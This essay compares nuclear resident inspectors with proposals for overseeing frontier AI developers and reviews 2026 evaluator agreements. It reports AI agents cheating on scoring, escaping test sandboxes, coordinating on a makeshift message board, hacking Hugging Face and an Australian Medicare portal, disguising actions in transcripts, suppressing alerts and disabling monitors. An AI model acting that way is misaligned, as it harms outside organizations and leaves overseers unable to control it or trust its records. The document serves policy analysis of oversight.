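# Whether resident regulators fit frontier AI labs whose work happens in code and the cloud

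## What a resident regulator does and who proposes one for AI developers

A resident regulator is a government official based on the premises of the company they oversee. The best-known examples are the inspectors whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, stations at nuclear power plants. People who want closer oversight of frontier AI developers, the few companies that build the most capable AI models, often imagine a similar official at OpenAI or Anthropic.

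Resident regulators are not an obvious fit for AI developers. A reactor stays in one place, and an inspector can walk around it. An AI model is a file of numbers, and the people who produce it may be working from home on computers that another company owns in another state. Some proposals for AI oversight still station an official in the developer's office, some have no resident, and some station a private evaluator there instead. Knowing what nuclear inspectors do each day helps in comparing these proposals.

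### The nuclear inspector

The program began as a trial in 1974, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* page, and the agency launched it formally in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident. Each plant has at least two residents. The NRC put the total at about 150 in 2022, including inspectors at nuclear fuel factories and reactor construction sites.

Resident inspectors start their day in the control room. In a picture booklet about the job, hosted on the website of Japan's nuclear regulator, the inspector gets the plant's status from the operators each morning, sits in on the "plan of the day" meeting and reports to the NRC's regional office. The NRC's *Plant Status* (2026), a manual chapter in force since July, gives more detailed directions. Residents check the control boards for readings that do not fit the plant's operating mode, read the operators' logs several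 times a week, and tour the areas that hold the riskiest equipment. On these tours they look for corrosion, loose anchor bolts, standing water, signs of tampering and workers too tired to do the job safely. Most of this is routine monitoring and need not appear in any inspection report. When a single question takes more than about half an hour, the inspector should switch to a formal inspection procedure.

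Federal regulation, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires the plant's owner to provide on-site office space (250 square feet is suggested) and to give residents "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees," once they have shown identification and complied with the site's access controls. Plant workers can also bring safety allegations directly to the resident.

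Resident inspectors have much less power to act than to inspect. An inspector who finds a significant problem raises it with the plant's operators and reports it to NRC management, and the agency then considers enforcement. Formal sanctions, set out in the NRC's enforcement manual, are left to the agency, which can modify, suspend or revoke a license and impose civil penalties. The NRC also has guidance on how inspectors should behave in a control room during an emergency so that they don't interfere with the operators' response.

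To keep residents from growing too close to their hosts, the agency reassigns them after seven years at most, discourages them from social activities that include plant employees, and requires them to disclose any earlier relationships with plant staff.

### Five features in one picture

The nuclear arrangement combines five things that a legislature could grant separately. Information powers give officials the legal right to see what the company has not published, including access to its records, systems and staff. Discretion lets them choose what to examine and how to respond, from raising a concern informally to suspending a license. Continuous attention means they receive information throughout the year, not just at an annual visit. A dedicated team stays with one company for years and learns its people and habits. Residence means the officials work from a desk at the company.

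Michael Bennett, who has argued for what he calls dedicated continuous supervision of AI developers, thinks on-site presence gets too much attention. He attributes the strength of nuclear and bank oversight to the other four features, and sees residence as only the most extreme form of dedication. In his view, using it is an operational choice that depends on where the evidence is. Nuclear safety depends on physical processes, so it makes sense to post people beside them. Bank supervisors can do almost everything remotely, and their practices differ. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which oversees national banks, tends to station staff in the banks' offices, while British regulators tend not to. Bennett expects AI to resemble finance, except for examinations in which the overseer needs access to the model's internals. He thinks those should happen at the developer's offices,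 for security, so that no copy of the model leaves with the regulator.

Oversight can also be continuous without a resident. FINRA, a private body that polices US securities dealers, uses algorithms to monitor reports of every transaction in the US securities markets. Bennett is wary of treating such feeds as the most intensive kind of oversight, since an algorithm can only process data in a standard format and will miss the odd remark or awkward answer that a person would follow up.

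The banking comparison supports part of Bennett's claim by showing that regulators can supervise a complex firm without being based there, and that serious regulators have chosen to do so. It is weaker evidence that they lose nothing by staying away. NRC residents hear allegations from workers who know them by sight, and they notice things that nobody has written down. Bennett grants that people who want to hide something from a supervisor can avoid company email and talk in person. That could be a reason for the supervisor to be in the building, although those people could also meet elsewhere.

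### How developers make and use a frontier model

Where to find evidence in an AI company depends on how the company builds its models. Building a frontier model produces its weights, the enormous set of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

The weights start out more or less random. A training run is a single long computing job spread over thousands of specialized chips. During the run, software feeds the model huge amounts of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After an immense number of repetitions, the model contains a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such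 as repairing a piece of software, inside a controlled setting called an environment. A program or another model scores each attempt, and the training software shifts the weights toward whatever earned a high score. The design of the tasks and scoring matters a lot, because training will reinforce cheating if cheating earns a high score.

During training, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current weights. Engineers use checkpoints to restart a job after a failure, test the model's progress, or start a new run. A developer therefore has a set of related copies that behave differently, rather than one model finished on a certain day, and it chooses one of them to release.

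The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill on federal oversight of AI, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose) and reinforcement learning. At 10^15 sustained operations a second per chip, 100,000 chips would reach that threshold in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

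Developers also use their own models before anyone outside can. In internal deployment, staff set a new model to writing code, running experiments or checking other models' work. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, notes that a week after OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached new users, the company revealed that it already had a stronger model working internally on famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Bennett expects the most serious future risks to arise at this stage, when developers use their most advanced models for AI research, and a regulator who only examines products at release would miss this stage.

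Little of this requires anyone to be near the machines. Developers own some of their computing capacity and rent much of the rest from cloud companies, whose data centers may be far from the developers' offices. An engineer with a laptop and the right permissions can start or stop a training run or copy a checkpoint between data centers. A third company may operate the storage that holds the weights.

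### Who would sit inside, and what they could stop

Five proposals for domestic oversight differ on whether regulators should be resident. Peter Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, written for the research organization GovAI, calls for government supervisors with wide powers to demand information. Bennett builds on Wills and adds a dedicated team and continuous attention. Leicht wants the government to put independent evaluators inside the developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, federally licensed private verifiers would do most of the examining. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would have the government examine developers itself, and private verifiers might join later.

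| Proposal | Who does the looking | What they would see | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wills | Public servants | Internal documents, meetings, staff at all levels, models not yet public | They could delay a deployment, require changes or revoke a license |
| Bennett | A government team for each developer, mostly remote, on site for examinations of a model's internals | Any evidence the developer's own safety staff rely on | Much the same as under Wills |
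| Leicht | A few staff of an independent evaluator, in the offices and the chat channels | Logs, internal discussion, executives on request | Nothing themselves; they would have an official to call |
| FRONTIER Act | Private auditors and licensed verifiers | Unredacted records, staff and systems, as far as reasonably necessary | Nothing themselves; the Secretary of Commerce could suspend development, release or internal use |
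| ARI | Government examiners, with a standing oversight team | Safety practices, test results, quarterly filings on automated AI research | Senior officials could halt work for 72 hours, and longer if they go to court |

Under Wills's scheme, a law would bar developers from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submit to supervision. Supervisors would begin with regular reports and some sharing of good practice between developers, and would impose delays or revoke licenses only if they found serious risks. Wills likes this approach because the state builds up knowledge before it commits itself to detailed rules that the technology will soon make obsolete. He also warns that officials with this much discretion can be arbitrary or overzealous, that they can become deferential to the firms they watch, and that the confidential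 material they hold makes them a target for hackers.

Bennett's supervisors would read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers) and the logs of its outputs. They would get versions of the model that have not learned to refuse dangerous requests, because those show what it can really do. In some cases they would need white-box access, meaning they could examine the weights and internal computations directly. He sees little reason for them to want the training algorithms, which are commercially valuable. The team would normally check how the company manages its risks, as bank supervisors do, and investigate further when something looked wrong, perhaps by trying to repeat a surprising safety test.

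Leicht's proposal comes closest to the popular image of the resident, with outsiders in the cafeteria and in the company's Slack, the chat service where staff discuss much of the work. He wants them to watch the company as a whole because he thinks many of the worst risks come from institutional decisions, such as how to set up a training run or a reinforcement learning environment, made long before there is a product to test. But he does not want them to be government officials, for four reasons. The US government currently lacks the talent. Several departments are fighting over who runs AI policy, so expertise one builds up could be useless if another wins, whereas an independent evaluator can work for whichever wins. Evaluators already know the developers' staff and can tell a joke from a warning. Finally, he thinks officials inside private companies would be too intrusive, and he cites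 the Chinese Communist Party's presence in Chinese firms as the example to avoid.

Three of those reasons stem from conditions in Washington in 2026 and could weaken with time, better hiring and a settled division of authority. The objection to placing officials inside private firms is one of principle and would remain, though it applies equally to the NRC's inspectors, whom Americans have accepted for almost fifty years. Like those inspectors, Leicht's evaluators could not shut anything down but would have a direct line to someone who could. They would, however, have no statutory backing. Leicht would have the White House start the arrangement by telling developers that it wants evaluators in place, on the theory that companies will not risk a fight with the administration. He concedes that this leaves a great deal to the executive's discretion. He would prefer a law but doubts that Congress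 will pass one in time.

The FRONTIER Act is the proposal with legal text. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a bill-tracking page, still listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it follows its own published safety framework. A "very large" one, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also have to retain an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess on an ongoing basis whether its precautions are adequate. That assessment would cover the company's internal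 use of its models as well as what it sells.

Both kinds of outsider would have strong rights to information. The developer would have to give the auditor timely access to all the materials, records, personnel and systems the auditor reasonably needs, though it could insist on review at its own premises and restrict copying and even note-taking. The verifier would get similar access on request and without redactions, subject to narrower security rules, and would have to describe any material limit on that access in its report. Neither provision stations a federal official at the developer or requires the verifier to work there. The bill allows on-premises review to protect the developer's secrets, which is close to the one use of residence that Bennett keeps.

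The Secretary of Commerce, not the verifier, has the power to stop work. A verifier who concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary, who may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists time limits of 45 days for a provisional order and 90 days for a final one, renewable only on a fresh finding. The bill sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, defining it as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that champions independent verification and welcomed the bill, still wants the government to have tools to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

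ARI agrees with Leicht that someone has to look inside AI developers, but reaches the opposite conclusion about who should do it. It sees no healthy market of private verifiers today, so it argues that the government must do the examining at first, with an oversight team modeled on the one the Federal Reserve keeps for each of the largest banks. Private verifiers could take over part of the checking later, but the government would always judge whether a developer's safety framework is good enough.

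### Four objections

Bennett objects that the risk is not in the physical plant, though he uses this only to argue against giving the regulator a desk at the lab. An NRC resident can find a leaking pipe that the operators missed, but an office full of laptops has no equivalent. If someone steals the weights, the originals are still there. If an engineer sets up a reinforcement learning environment that rewards deception, a visitor standing behind the chair sees a person editing a text file. On this view, a resident would mostly supply reassurance, and false reassurance could be worse than none because the public would think somebody was watching. Leicht would reply that the risk starts with decisions, and that people reveal how they make decisions to those around them. How much this helps depends on whether the revealing conversations happen in the building or in chat channels and documents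 that an overseer could read from anywhere.

Leicht is also the bluntest on expertise. If national security officials sat down with a developer's safety team, he writes, the team would "grab their pizza, and leave," and a chat channel that an official joined would go quiet. A more serious problem is that an official who cannot read a training log has to rely on the company's explanation of it, so being on site does not help. Companies can pay far more than the state, as Wills notes, so officials who learn to read the logs will get job offers from the companies they oversee. The NRC had an easier task because it teaches its inspectors a mature engineering discipline. It examines them before a qualification board and sends them for refresher training on their own reactor type every three years. Nobody could write an equivalent exam for frontier AI yet, because the field has no agreed measure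 of whether a model is safe. ARI, however, believes that a government with special hiring and pay authority can sustain deep expertise, and that it will run short of examiners before it runs short of competence.

The speed of AI development is a stronger objection to scheduled inspections than to resident regulators. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, says that AI "moves faster than any law can keep up with," but he is arguing against rules fixed in statute, and Leicht gives the same speed as his main reason for putting people inside labs permanently. A reactor inspector learns a machine that will be recognizably the same in ten years. At an AI developer, the checkpoint an overseer examined on Monday may have no users by the time the report is ready, and the staff may already be working with its successor. ARI identifies the automation of AI research as the capability most likely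 to outrun any fixed review cycle, and if models come to launch and judge experiments themselves, there may be no meetings for a resident to attend. Speed threatens continuous oversight only if events outpace the residents' ability to read and act, which depends on staffing and tools as much as on the law.

None of these authors presses the objection that the work is spread too widely, but it makes choosing a building for a resident difficult. A nuclear plant has a fence, a gate and a control room, and two inspectors can get to know all of it. A frontier developer may have offices in several cities, engineers who rarely visit any of them, contractors elsewhere, and training runs in data centers that belong to cloud companies, with which the overseer may have no legal relationship. An inspector at headquarters would see only the work that passed through headquarters. Posting inspectors at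 every site would take a large staff, and most of them would be looking at racks of identical machines without knowing which job was running on which. Even the FRONTIER Act partly reflects the assumption that the work happens at a developer's own offices. To register with the Commerce Department, a large developer would have to list its principal place of business and every office it maintains in the United States, but the list of required contents does not mention data centers.

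## Where the risks in an AI developer arise and what records they leave

A desk at headquarters helps an overseer only if problems start there or people discuss them there. To find out whether they do, the table follows a single model from its first training run to its release at a typical developer, though companies divide the work differently. In the table and the text after it, an agent is a model that works through a long task on its own using software tools, and a transcript is the full text of what the agent reasoned and did.

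| Stage | Main hazard | Who decides | Records | Would a person in the building learn more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training | Theft of the weights | Executives and research leads | Job logs, chip use, logs of who opened stored checkpoints | Very little, except about the staff who hold access |
| Reinforcement learning | Bad behavior that the scoring rewards | Researchers who write the tasks and the scoring | Task code, scores, transcripts | Yes, about why a task looks as it does and who doubted it |
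| Checkpoint tests | Undisclosed capability; agents leaving the test environment | Evaluation staff, then safety committees | Scores, test settings, transcripts, network logs | Somewhat, mainly about tests that nobody ran |
| Internal deployment | Agents acting beyond their instructions | Team managers and security staff | Usage logs, permissions, monitoring alerts | Yes, about how staff treat the alerts; hardly at all about what the agents did |
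| Release | Undisclosed capability; misuse by customers | Executives | Published safety reports, committee papers, customer logs | Yes, about dissent before the decision |

### What the records can and cannot show

During initial training, the model can do little by itself, and the worry is that somebody copies it. An inspector in the office would not see this happen, but a storage log might show it within minutes. Even the developer can struggle to keep track of the copies. In its technical report on the July 2026 incident described below, OpenAI wrote that it had locked down all the weights of a family of research models by July 23. On July 29 it found one more little-used checkpoint from the same family.

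During reinforcement learning, a model can pick up habits that nobody chose. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that was asked to recreate a software package. The agent obtained the original, copied it into its answer and earned a high score. When OpenAI reviewed one training run, it found that elaborate cheating had become more common as the run went on and that the scoring had reinforced it. The transcripts contained the evidence, but OpenAI found the pattern only in retrospect, with monitoring tools it had improved using the Hugging Face incident.

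Transcripts are less useful for explaining why developers trained a model as they did. OpenAI had trained the research model at the center of the incident to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. An overseer would see the persistence in the transcripts, but to learn why researchers wanted so much of it, and whether anyone had argued for less, the overseer would have to ask them or find the discussion in their documents.

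Checkpoint tests produce scores, which can mislead an overseer who doesn't know the test settings. In one cybersecurity test, OpenAI measured how often its models tried to break into infrastructure, and the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and software used in the public ChatGPT. An overseer would need both rates to judge the model well. A test that nobody ran leaves no score, so someone has to notice that it is missing and ask about it.

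Agents deployed internally work on live company systems, and a company may allow this without a formal meeting, since giving engineers a better coding tool looks like ordinary business. Before July 2026, OpenAI had automated monitors reading the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents. But monitors are also software, and agents may be able to access them. California's complaint against OpenAI cites an October disclosure by the company that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

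Release produces the most paperwork, and afterwards anyone with an account can test the product, so an overseer inside the company has less of an advantage over outsiders than at any earlier stage.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running checkpoint tests in July 2026 when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must find and exploit a weakness in software. To measure its models' full capabilities, OpenAI had left off the safeguards used in its public products. Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the research model's agents carried out most of the attack.

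Each agent was supposed to work alone in a closed environment, but agents left notes for one another on a shared internal service, which became a message board, and some got onto the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the board between July 8 and July 13. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

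Many of these agents had tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The attack lasted from July 11 to July 13. Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected its data. On July 19 an alert about odd activity on OpenAI's network led its staff to the test runs. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files their agents had used, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the breach. OpenAI had taken a week after the attack ended to learn that its own agents carried it out, and it told the public on July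 21.

The early explanation also changed. In its first notice, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had gone to Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. METR, whose investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August, concluded that the agents were mainly looking for information about how the scoring program worked. Anyone watching live would have had only hours to interpret the same material.

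### What three overseers could have known

An overseer with live access to the records would have had several chances to act before July 11. Agents began leaving notes on the shared service on May 12, and by May 26 some had reached the internet. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and to the improvised message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, after an outage, security staff found that agents had gained administrator control of the shared service. The staff took the service offline and tightened its controls, and testing resumed on July 7. A new message board appeared the next day.

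The staff on call on June 27 had all the access they needed and let the test run, so access alone would not have been enough. An overseer with the same alert would have needed better judgment than theirs, or a rule to follow instead. OpenAI has since adopted such a rule. It expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

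The most useful live record would have come from OpenAI's monitors for reading agents' reasoning, which covered many training runs and most internal coding but did not run on these tests. The company estimates that the system it now uses would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, so by about July 10. This is probably a best case, because OpenAI made the estimate in hindsight, after tuning its monitors to this behavior. Still, the estimate suggests that the value of live records to an overseer depends heavily on which activities the developer has chosen to monitor.

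The agents had also interfered with the records. METR found that agents had disguised some of their actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that on July 19 agents inside OpenAI's systems were able to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Because agents could partly rewrite the transcripts, it would be safer for an overseer to also have a second record, such as network logs, on a system the agents cannot reach.

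For a resident with a desk and ordinary staff contacts, a lot would have depended on whom he or she knew. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the July 5 outage did not know the board existed or understand what communication between agents meant. A resident who knew the first team and sat in on the leaders' meetings might, six days before the attack began, have connected what the two groups knew. This is the best argument in the episode for giving a resident a desk, but it depends on the resident having talked to the right team, one of a great many at the company.

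The timing of the incident also weakens the case for stationing a resident in the office. The alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 all came on weekends, and the attack began on a Saturday. A resident who kept office hours would have heard about each of them on Monday at the earliest, from staff who had already decided what to do. Residents could take turns being on call, but they would then be working from phone alerts, much as a remote overseer would.

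An overseer who relied on quarterly reports would have learned of the attack from the news. The second quarter, which ended on June 30, included both the late-May sighting and the June 27 alert, but staff did not think the alert serious enough to stop a test, so they would probably not have reported it to the government. A report covering July could not have arrived before the end of September, eleven weeks after the attack.

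### The Medicare portal and three separate delays

Hugging Face noticed its intruder within days. An intrusion can go undiscovered for much longer when the victim doesn't notice it, as happened with another OpenAI agent on June 18, 2026 (June 19 in Australia). The agent was researching public spending on medicine through a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked its access to some information, the agent bypassed the restriction and reached files that were not public. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that its review had found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor."

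The government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, and the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* shows three separate delays.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the incident. Its security team had documented it by August 12, during a review of billions of agent runs that the company began after the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI took another 29 days to tell Australia. On September 10 it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tip-offs from the public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken "way too long."

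The remaining nine days passed inside the Australian government. The email arrived at 2:42 a.m., and Services Australia's staff first saw it during a daily inbox check the following afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard on September 19. The country's AI Safety Institute found out the same day, after a ministerial aide texted to ask whether anyone had told it.

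Different kinds of oversight would help with different delays. Only monitoring at the time of the incident could have shortened the first, because nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to report until the review, and a resident would not have known either. The second delay began once OpenAI had a written entry about the incident. Anyone entitled to read that entry, on site or in another city, could have called Canberra in August if a law allowed or required it. A quarterly report covering August would have been slower than what actually happened, because it would have come out after September 30. An overseer in San Francisco could have done little to shorten the third delay, except by knowing a better address to write to.

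The review had to go through billions of runs partly because developers have no common practice for recording such episodes as they occur. The Decoder reported that METR wants developers to log incidents of agent misbehavior systematically and investigate the most serious ones. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also hacked real systems during tests. Such a log would give overseers something short to read, but the developer's staff would still decide what went into it.

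### What the law reaches

The Hugging Face attack did not trigger the incident-reporting duty in California's frontier AI law, which took effect on January 1, 2026. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the largest developers must notify the governor's emergency services office of a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The state need not publish the notice. By KQED's account, the Medicare episode would not trigger the duty either, because it injured nobody.

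The federal FRONTIER Act would reach further, since its verifiers would also look at internal use. Its emergency powers, however, apply only when a catastrophe is imminent. A warning sign like the one on June 27 would probably not meet that test, and the unheeded warning signs were what mattered in July.

With no specific statute to rely on, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under general law in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. The suit makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Under the state's Unfair Competition Law, Bonta alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing and let agents enter other organizations' systems without authorization. He also alleges that unsafe training and testing amount to a public nuisance, meaning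 a harm to the community at large. The complaint relies on OpenAI's own reports to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Nobody has confirmed that these episodes were 80 separate cyberattacks.

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri, who objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge" that every major lab has identified. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem. No court has ruled on the allegations.

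The state wants court orders changing how OpenAI works, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 episodes as one violation, each defendant would owe about $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court might count differently, but the orders could matter more, though they would come long after the events. Bonta's office served its subpoena in October, three months after the attack, and a lawsuit of this kind lets a state examine a company's records only after something has gone publicly wrong.

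### Where "the risk is not physical" overreaches

Bennett's objection to giving a regulator a desk at the lab is right about agents, since nobody watching an engineer work would have seen 1,200 of them exchanging messages. It is less convincing about weights, which are stored on drives in some building and pass through the memory of particular chips whenever the model runs. A thief could get at them through a technician who services those machines, or through an employee with the right permissions who is angry, in debt or under threat from a foreign government. As part of its response in July, OpenAI wiped and reinstalled compromised machines, moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage and began changing the keys that protect them. An overseer can check from records whether such steps happened, but it is easier to judge the people who hold the keys, or the locks on the doors, in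 person. Most of those doors are at data centers, though, and the usual proposal would put the resident in an office.

The objection also does not account for how people make decisions. Staff on call discussed the June 27 alert and concluded that the test could continue. Others decided which activities the monitors would cover and left out the tests that went wrong. OpenAI published the outcomes of these decisions, but a training log would not contain the reasons for them. METR's proposed method for investigating incidents, described in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, therefore includes employee interviews as well as transcripts and a study of the training conditions.

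OpenAI seems to accept this. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes its November list of what outside evaluators would get to see, which includes checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, as well as discussions with the researchers and engineers who did the work. Those discussions could take place over video, but an interviewer has to know that there is something to ask about. In late May, only one team could have told an interviewer about the message board, and its observation had not reached the leaders who needed it.

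## What outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI were allowed to see in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let researchers from private organizations work inside the company as embedded evaluators. No law required this and no government official took part, so it did not directly test resident regulators. It is still the closest any AI lab has come to having them, and the terms of the agreements give a fair idea of what a developer will show outsiders when it has the choice.

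### The September pledges

On September 12, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down and proposing that outside evaluators be placed inside the leading labs. He named METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, as a suitable evaluator, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), an Associated Press story. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that day to do the same and promised evaluators "employee-like access," which would mean using the internal tools, reading the documents and talking to staff much as the developer's own risk team does.

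Both companies also made promises about publication. According to an October Reuters story in The Indian Express, Amodei had said evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control," and OpenAI had spoken of "editorial independence" a few days later.

On September 29, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord lists four safety measures, including independent evaluation. Trump has called it "morally binding," but it has no legal force. It does not specify how evaluators should work, what they may see or who picks them.

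Between February 16 and March 16, METR had already reviewed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on terms the companies accepted voluntarily. It assessed the risk that AI agents inside the companies might start running without permission. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and see the raw chain of thought, and shared non-public information about the model's abilities and how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish, and METR then wrote the public version.

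No company had the right to approve that public version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes this as progress, because earlier contracts required METR to submit some reports for approval. The companies received a near-final draft a week before publication, only as notice.

In return, METR accepted substantial limits on what it could report. A company could withdraw silently at any point before it had cleared its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company started the exercise and left. Companies could remove any non-public information about themselves, and METR flagged a removal only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledges that it needed to stay on good terms with the companies. It contested few redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering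 claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

### The dispute over publication

People familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as October 5, even after the September pledges, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One of those people said Anthropic's position in its talks with some evaluators had shifted by October 8.

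The companies worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One person said the precautions under discussion included having lab employees observe the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. The worry is reasonable, because someone who watches a company train a model for months learns things a competitor would pay for. The same facts often show how risky the model is, so a company can have an honest commercial reason for removing the passage a reader most needs.

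Anthropic replied that "significant control" did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it kept the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators while they learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose any major redactions. Reuters had also seen a contract, of a type the labs already use, that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

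The investigation of the Hugging Face attack had already shown how much an evaluator can depend on the host's goodwill. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had only two days at OpenAI at first and six in the end. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after pointing out gaps. They praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave and stood by their findings, but said that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had shaped some of their decisions in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

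Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, made the same point about evaluators in general. She told Reuters that they know their privileged access "comes at a cost." In September, more than 200 researchers, among them the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter listing minimum conditions, including independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

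### METR inside Anthropic

On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic was encouraging its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend). Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision.

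Encouraging staff to treat the evaluators as colleagues may matter more than providing office space. An engineer might then mention something like the agents' message board, which an outsider would not have known to ask about.

METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture (the design of its neural network), according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. An evaluator can probably answer most questions about incidents or internal use without knowing the architecture. Excluding it would matter more if Anthropic adopted a design in which the model did much of its reasoning without writing it out. Monitors that read the reasoning would then catch less, and METR would want to know why.

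METR may publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without prior approval. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions, which CNA says cover areas such as customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal the withheld material. Readers cannot settle such a dispute without seeing the redacted passage, but Anthropic has just promised independence and would probably rather avoid one.

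Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and only METR has reached the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information than METR but have similar publication rights. Those in the bottom tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the bottom tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access after that review. Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face.

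The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic chose it in September for work that includes model evaluations and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Anthropic and Faculty had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. In mid-October, Anthropic still described all its partnerships except the one with METR as early-stage, with more limited access.

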